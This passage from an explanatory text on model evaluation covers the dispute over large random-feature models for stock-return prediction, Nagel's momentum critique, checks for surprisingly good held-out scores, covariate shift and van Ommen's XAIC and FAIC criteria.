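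The choice of measure can also limit what a backtest shows. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* shows that some tenfold increases in human working time are much easier for AI systems than others, so exponential growth in this measure may not mean steady progress in ability. Three of Epoch AI's measures concern programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. AI systems did worse on the tasks in METR's November 2026 update that call for judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI systems useful.

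The choice among the surviving curves makes little difference to a forecast a few months ahead, so an analyst can use the simplest. For a forecast several years ahead, the analyst should give the dates from each surviving curve, including one that levels off, and say that the backtest does not distinguish between them.

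## When held-out accuracy misleads

A held-out score can't show why a model predicted well, and the cause may not last. Suppose a restaurant's model predicts daily customer numbers accurately because a nearby theatre has a show every Friday. If the theatre closes, the predictions will go wrong, even though the held-out score was correct when the analyst computed it.

A very large model of the US stock market may be a case of misleading held-out accuracy. Financial economists agree that it did well on held-out months, but they have argued for several years about why.

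### Thousands of features and twelve months of data

Economists have tried to forecast stock market returns for more than a century, with little success on new data. In *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (2022; published in the Journal of Finance in 2024), Kelly, Malamud and Zhou argue that earlier models were too small. They predicted the US market's return each month from the previous month's return and 14 standard predictors, such as dividend yields and interest rates, using data from 1926 to 2020.

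They expanded the 15 inputs into thousands of random Fourier features:

1. Draw 15 random numbers from a normal distribution, multiply each input by one of them, and add up the results.
2. Double the total and take its sine and its cosine, which gives two features.
3. Repeat the first two steps with new random numbers until there are enough features, up to 12,000.
4. Fit a ridge regression of the market's return on the features, using only the latest 12 months.
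5. Forecast the next month's return, move the window forward by a month, and fit the regression again.

Kelly and colleagues ran this procedure with 1,000 sets of random numbers and averaged the performance figures. They also tried windows of 60 and 120 months. They split the data by date, as forecasting requires, so every forecast was for a month that came after the training window.

They judged the forecasts partly by a trading strategy that invests in proportion to the forecast. The strategy's Sharpe ratio, a measure of return per unit of risk, is its average return divided by the standard deviation of its returns. The information ratio is a similar figure for the part of the return that does not come from holding the market. The table gives yearly ratios. "Linear" means a ridge regression on the 15 original inputs.

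| Window | Model | Penalty | Out-of-sample R-squared | Sharpe ratio | Information ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | Linear | Almost none | −9,764% | −0.11 | −0.16 |
| 12 months | Linear | Heavy | −3.8% | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| 12 months | Random features | Heavy | 0.6% | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| 60 months | Linear | Heavy | −0.5% | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| 60 months | Random features | Heavy | 0.5% | 0.42 | 0.25 |
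| 120 months | Linear | Heavy | 0.1% | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| 120 months | Random features | Heavy | 0.3% | 0.41 | 0.24 |

R-squared and the Sharpe ratio sometimes disagree. With 120 months, the linear model has the lower R-squared but the higher Sharpe ratio. With 12 months, the two penalized models have almost the same Sharpe ratio, although their R-squared values differ by 4.4 percentage points. The theory in the paper gives a formula that helps to explain this:

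R-squared = [2 × average(forecast × return) − average(forecast²)] / average(return²)

If forecasts account for 1 per cent of the variance, doubling them reduces R-squared to zero, and multiplying them by five reduces it to −15 per cent. The strategy's Sharpe ratio stays the same, because its average return and risk grow by the same factor. Kelly and colleagues conclude that R-squared is a poor measure of a forecast's economic value. That is reasonable for an investor who can scale the positions down, but not for someone who needs accurate forecasts. The Sharpe ratios also have standard errors of about 0.1, so most of the differences between the penalized models are too small to rank them.

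The formula compares a forecast with a forecast of zero, not with the average return in the training data. The market has usually risen, so always forecasting its average return would give a positive R-squared.

The paper's main theorem explains why a larger model might do better. Suppose the true relationship depends on many features and the analyst observes only some of them. Adding features brings the model closer to the true relationship but increases the estimation variance. Kelly and colleagues prove that, with the best ridge penalty, the better approximation outweighs the added variance, so R-squared and the Sharpe ratio both rise with every increase in the share of features included. The theorem assumes that predictive power is spread evenly over the features on average. In their data, the Sharpe ratio also generally rose with the number of features. Kelly's practical advice in *The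 Virtue of Complexity* (2025) is "Use the largest P you can compute", where P is the number of features.

### Nagel's objection

Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, examines what these forecasts consist of. A ridge forecast is a weighted sum of the training outcomes, so with a 12-month window it is a weighted sum of the last 12 monthly returns. The weights depend only on the inputs. With thousands of random features, they depend on how similar the inputs are in each pair of months:

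similarity = exp(−2 × squared distance between the two months' inputs)

The similarity between two months is 0.61 when their inputs are 0.5 apart and 0.14 when they are 1 apart. Most of the inputs, such as the dividend yield, change slowly, so the months most similar to the present are usually the most recent. Their returns get the most weight, which makes the forecast a momentum strategy, a bet that recent gains will continue. When the inputs are volatile, even neighbouring months are dissimilar, so all the weights shrink and the bets get smaller.

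With decades of data, the same method could learn from the inputs by finding past months when the dividend yield and interest rates were close to today's and averaging the returns that followed. A 12-month window is too short to include matches from the distant past.

Nagel imitated the strategy with a rule that needs no regression:

forecast = (0.05 / V) × (12r₁ + 11r₂ + … + 1r₁₂) / 78

where r₁ is the latest month's return, r₁₂ is the oldest, and V is the average variance of the inputs over the window. Nagel then tested both on the real data and on two artificial versions. In one version, Nagel randomly flipped the signs of the monthly surprises in the inputs, which destroyed most of their predictive information but kept their persistence and volatility. In the other, Nagel added a random series to the returns so that high returns tended to precede low ones.

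| Data | Information ratio, random features | Information ratio, momentum rule |
|---|---|---|
| Real data | 0.255 | 0.388 |
| Inputs with random signs | 0.228 | 0.388 |
| Returns that tend to reverse | −0.193 | −0.432 |

The random features did almost as well with scrambled inputs as with real ones. On the returns that reverse, they still followed a momentum strategy and lost money. No method could have detected these reversals from 12 months of data, because the added series has correlations of only −0.15 and −0.19 with its own values one and two months earlier, and chance alone often produces correlations of 0.3 in a sample that small.

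Kelly and colleagues had already found that their random-feature strategy earned significantly more than ordinary 12-month momentum. Nagel's rule, unlike ordinary momentum, bets less when the inputs are volatile. Allowing for this rule reduces the random-feature strategy's extra return by about two-thirds, and the remainder is no longer statistically significant.

Nagel also identifies a smaller source of the apparent accuracy. Kelly and colleagues divided each return by the market's recent volatility. The scaled returns are partly predictable even if the original returns are not, because the average return is larger relative to volatility in calm periods. Nagel estimates that this makes about 0.43 per cent of the variance predictable, close to the R-squared values of 0.3 to 0.6 per cent in the first table. Without the division, the information ratio for the nearly unpenalized random features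 falls from 0.296 to 0.255.

Nagel calculates how much a regression could learn from 12 observations if the true relationship had 12,000 equally important features. At the noise level Kelly and colleagues assume in their examples, the annual Sharpe ratio would be about 0.02. Even with no noise, it would be only about 0.1, because 12 observations reveal at most 12 of the 12,000 directions in which the inputs can vary. The reported ratios of 0.4 and above must therefore have another source.

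### The reply and the work of 2026

In *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity* (2025, revised November 2025), Kelly and Malamud answer that the criticisms "ultimately have little bearing" on the original theory or findings. They distinguish a model's nominal complexity, such as its number of features, from its effective complexity, which also depends on how strongly the fitting method constrains the model. One measure of effective complexity, the effective number of parameters, cannot exceed 12 when there are 12 training months, however many features the model has.

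The regression with 12,000 features behaves as if it had a dozen parameters or fewer, which helps explain why it doesn't fail badly. But this also makes it poor evidence for the benefits of having thousands of parameters.

Nagel describes another placebo test, in which Kelly and Malamud used artificial inputs that were as persistent as the real ones but had constant volatility. The strategy's advantage disappeared. Nagel replies that constant volatility removes the part of the strategy that adjusts the size of the bets. Together, the two placebo tests suggest that the profits depend more on changes in the inputs' volatility than on the inputs' levels or direction. Nagel acknowledges that these changes might contain real information about future returns, which flipping the inputs' signs would not remove.

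Nagel designed the momentum rule after studying the model's weights, so its higher information ratio doesn't show that an investor in 1930 would have chosen it.

Later work has mostly supported Nagel on this dataset. Elmore and Strauss (2025) found that the heavily penalized forecasts have a 97.5 per cent correlation with the average return over the previous 12 months. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain why in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*. In a ridge regression with an intercept, a heavier penalty shrinks the slopes towards zero, so the forecast approaches the average return in the training window, which is a momentum forecast when the window is 12 months.

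Kelly and colleagues left out the intercept, but their features had non-zero averages, so the regression could reproduce the average return through them. When Guo and colleagues subtracted the averages from the features, the forecasting power vanished. They also found that real inputs did not do significantly better than randomly resampled ones. The unpenalized model's error showed double descent, but even the second descent did not bring it below the error of the historical average. They prove that if the inputs have no predictive power, the best penalty is infinite, though the proof assumes independent errors, which is only approximately true of real returns.

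The theorem still holds under its assumptions, and Nagel reproduced the published information ratio, so the reported performance is not a calculation error. But both Nagel and Guo et al. have shown that this performance is weak evidence that large models can learn from a year of data. They have not shown that large models are useless in finance, and Nagel expects such models to help when there is enough data and shrinkage.

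Some evidence of this comes from work that prices many individual stocks and so has far more data for each month. In *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity*, Afsharhajari and Li (2026) found that Sharpe ratios rose as they added candidate features. The gains eventually levelled off when a model used all the candidates, but continued when the method selected no more features than there were training months. Their results favour searching a large set of features and keeping few of them.

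### Checking a surprisingly good score

The tests in this dispute also work outside finance. An analyst who gets an unexpectedly good held-out score can run four checks:

1. Score simple baselines on the same held-out cases. For sales forecasts, these might be last week's figure and the average of the past month. Include a rule that imitates what the method might do mechanically, as Nagel's momentum rule does.
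2. Find out what the model uses. If its predictions are weighted sums of training outcomes, look at the weights. For a forest or a neural network, scramble the inputs one at a time and see which changes affect the predictions.
3. Run the whole procedure on artificial data with a known answer. One version should contain no signal, and another should contain the opposite of the pattern that the model seems to have found.
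4. Score the procedure in other periods and populations, without adjusting it for them.

A paired standard error shows whether the model's lead over a baseline could be due to chance. If it could, the baseline is usually the better choice, because the analyst knows why it works and can notice when that reason no longer applies.

The second check, refitting the model without one input, can mislead when that input affects the predictions indirectly. Kelly and colleagues did this for each input in turn. Removing the previous month's return lowered R-squared by 1.9 percentage points, more than removing any other input, and they concluded that the model uses short-term changes in its inputs. But removing an input also changes how similar the months look, and therefore the weights on past returns. The change in weights could also explain the loss of accuracy.

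For the third check, the artificial data must keep the features of the real data that could produce a good score without learning. The two placebo tests gave opposite results because only one kept the changes in volatility. A good score on data with no signal may also indicate leakage.

The fourth check raised some doubts. Kelly and colleagues report information ratios about half as large for 1975–2020 as for the earlier years, and Nagel finds that almost all the gains came before the end of the 1970s. Other markets gave more support, as Kelly reports the same rise in the Sharpe ratio with complexity for international equities, futures and bonds. But this does not settle why the model works, because a momentum strategy would also do well in any market where momentum had been profitable.

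Past data cannot show how well a model will predict once many people use it. *Algometrics* (2026) points out that trading on forecasts can change the prices being forecast. For example, a pattern may disappear when enough traders copy the strategy that exploits it. The paper therefore argues that a historical benchmark does not estimate performance in use unless someone has measured this effect or shown that it is small.

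### When the inputs change

If momentum stops predicting returns, the relationship between inputs and outcomes has changed. A model can also do worse when that relationship stays the same and only the distribution of inputs changes, which statisticians call covariate shift. For example, a hospital may develop a model on data from mostly young patients and then use it in a clinic where most patients are old.

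A random split does not reveal this problem because the held-out cases have the same mix of inputs as the training cases. Suppose 20 per cent of the hospital's patients are over 70 and 60 per cent of the clinic's are. The table gives the average error of two models.

| Model | Patients under 70 | Patients over 70 | Random split at the hospital | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 4.0 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
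| B | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 2.3 |

Model A has the lower error on the held-out data, but model B has the lower error at the clinic. The analyst can correct for this with importance weighting, which requires the ages of the clinic's patients but not their outcomes. Each held-out patient over 70 gets a weight of 60/20 = 3, and each younger patient gets 40/80 = 0.5. The weighted errors are then 2.8 for model A and 2.3 for model B, the same as at the clinic. The method becomes unreliable when few held-out cases resemble the new ones, because a handful of cases then determines the score.

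### XAIC and FAIC

AIC has a similar problem, because it estimates error at the training inputs. van Ommen (2015), in *Better predictions when models are wrong or underspecified*, adapts it to new inputs that the analyst already knows. Half of AIC's penalty of 2k allows for the extra error on fresh outcomes at the training inputs. The extra-sample criterion, XAIC, recalculates that half for the new inputs and keeps the other:

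XAIC = −2 × maximized log-likelihood + k + κ

For a linear model with a known noise variance,

κ = (n/m) × tr[X′ᵀX′(XᵀX)⁻¹]

where X is the table of n training inputs and X′ is the table of m new inputs. If the model also estimates the noise variance, κ is larger by 1. A small-sample version adds (k + κ)(k + 1)/(n − k − 1). When the new inputs are the same as the training inputs, κ equals k, and the criteria become AIC and AICc.

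For a straight line with one input that has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in the training data, κ at a new input x is 1 + x². For a flat line, κ is 1 everywhere. AIC's penalty for adding the slope is always 2, but XAIC's is 1 + x², which is 1 at the centre of the data and 17 at x = 4. XAIC's penalty grows because an error in the slope affects predictions more the farther x is from the centre.

XAIC applies to a whole set or distribution of new inputs. The focused version, FAIC, sets X′ to the single case the analyst wants to predict, so it may select a different model for each case. Its predictions can jump where the selected model changes, and they are harder to explain than those of a single model.

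Even when new cases come from the same population as the training cases, κ is larger than k on average, except in a trivial case. Van Ommen proves that the gap grows with model size, so AIC tends to choose models that are too large. In the earlier example with 50 cases and 40 useless inputs, κ averages about 257, while k is 42.

For least squares with a known noise variance, κ equals the effective parameter count that Curth and colleagues later defined for new inputs.

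### How the new criteria performed

van Ommen first tested the criteria on polynomials of degree 0 to 6. Each dataset had 100 training inputs from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. In one experiment the true curve was the line x + 2, and in the other it was the absolute value of x, which no polynomial matches exactly. The table gives the average degree chosen over 100 datasets, using the small-sample versions of AIC, XAIC and FAIC.

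| Criterion | True curve x + 2 | True curve: absolute value of x |
|---|---|---|
| AIC | 1.33 | 5.38 |
| BIC | 1.02 | 4.70 |
| Generalized cross-validation | 1.38 | 5.49 |
| XAIC, new inputs like the training inputs | 1.10 | 3.57 |
| XAIC, new inputs twice as spread out | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| FAIC at x = 0 | 1.94 | 5.56 |
| FAIC at x = 4 | 1.00 | 0.54 |

FAIC chose complex curves at the centre, where there were many training cases, and very simple ones at x = 4, where there were almost none. In the first experiment the true relationship was a straight line, so FAIC lost accuracy near the centre, where it often chose something more complex. But averaged over the training distribution, its squared error around the true line was about a twentieth of AIC's.

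The second test was closer to an ordinary regression problem. Each model used a different subset of six inputs, and every subset was included. The training inputs followed one of three distributions with the same mean and covariance as the new inputs, so any shift was mild. The table gives the squared error relative to the true function, multiplied by 1,000.

| Criterion | No shift, 60 cases | Uniform training inputs, 60 cases | Training inputs clustered near the centre with some far out, 60 cases | No shift, 100 cases |
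|---|---|---|---|---|
| XAIC | 11.9 | 12.3 | 14.4 | 7.0 |
| FAIC | 12.3 | 12.7 | 13.3 | 7.7 |
| AIC | 12.5 | 12.6 | 15.6 | 7.0 |
| BIC | 11.3 | 12.8 | 14.0 | 7.3 |
| Generalized cross-validation | 12.9 | 13.1 | 15.3 | 7.2 |

XAIC did at least as well as AIC in every column. FAIC was best when the density of the training inputs varied most, but did worse than AIC in two of the other three columns. Van Ommen attributes FAIC's worse results partly to the higher variance of its estimates. Because the noise variance on this scale is 100, replacing AIC with XAIC lowers the total error on new cases by at most about 1 per cent. Averaging the models' predictions, with weights based on each criterion, helped more than changing the criterion. With AIC, for example, averaging reduced the error in the first column from 12.5 to 10.1.

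XAIC and FAIC adjust for estimation variance at the new inputs, but not for a curve that has the wrong shape there. In the experiment with the absolute value of x, the true outcome at x = 4 is 4. Even with unlimited training data from the same distribution, the best quadratic would predict about 6.8 there and the best flat line about 0.8. Almost no training cases lie that far out, so the log-likelihood hardly reflects these errors. The analyst would have to measure some outcomes near x = 4 to detect them.
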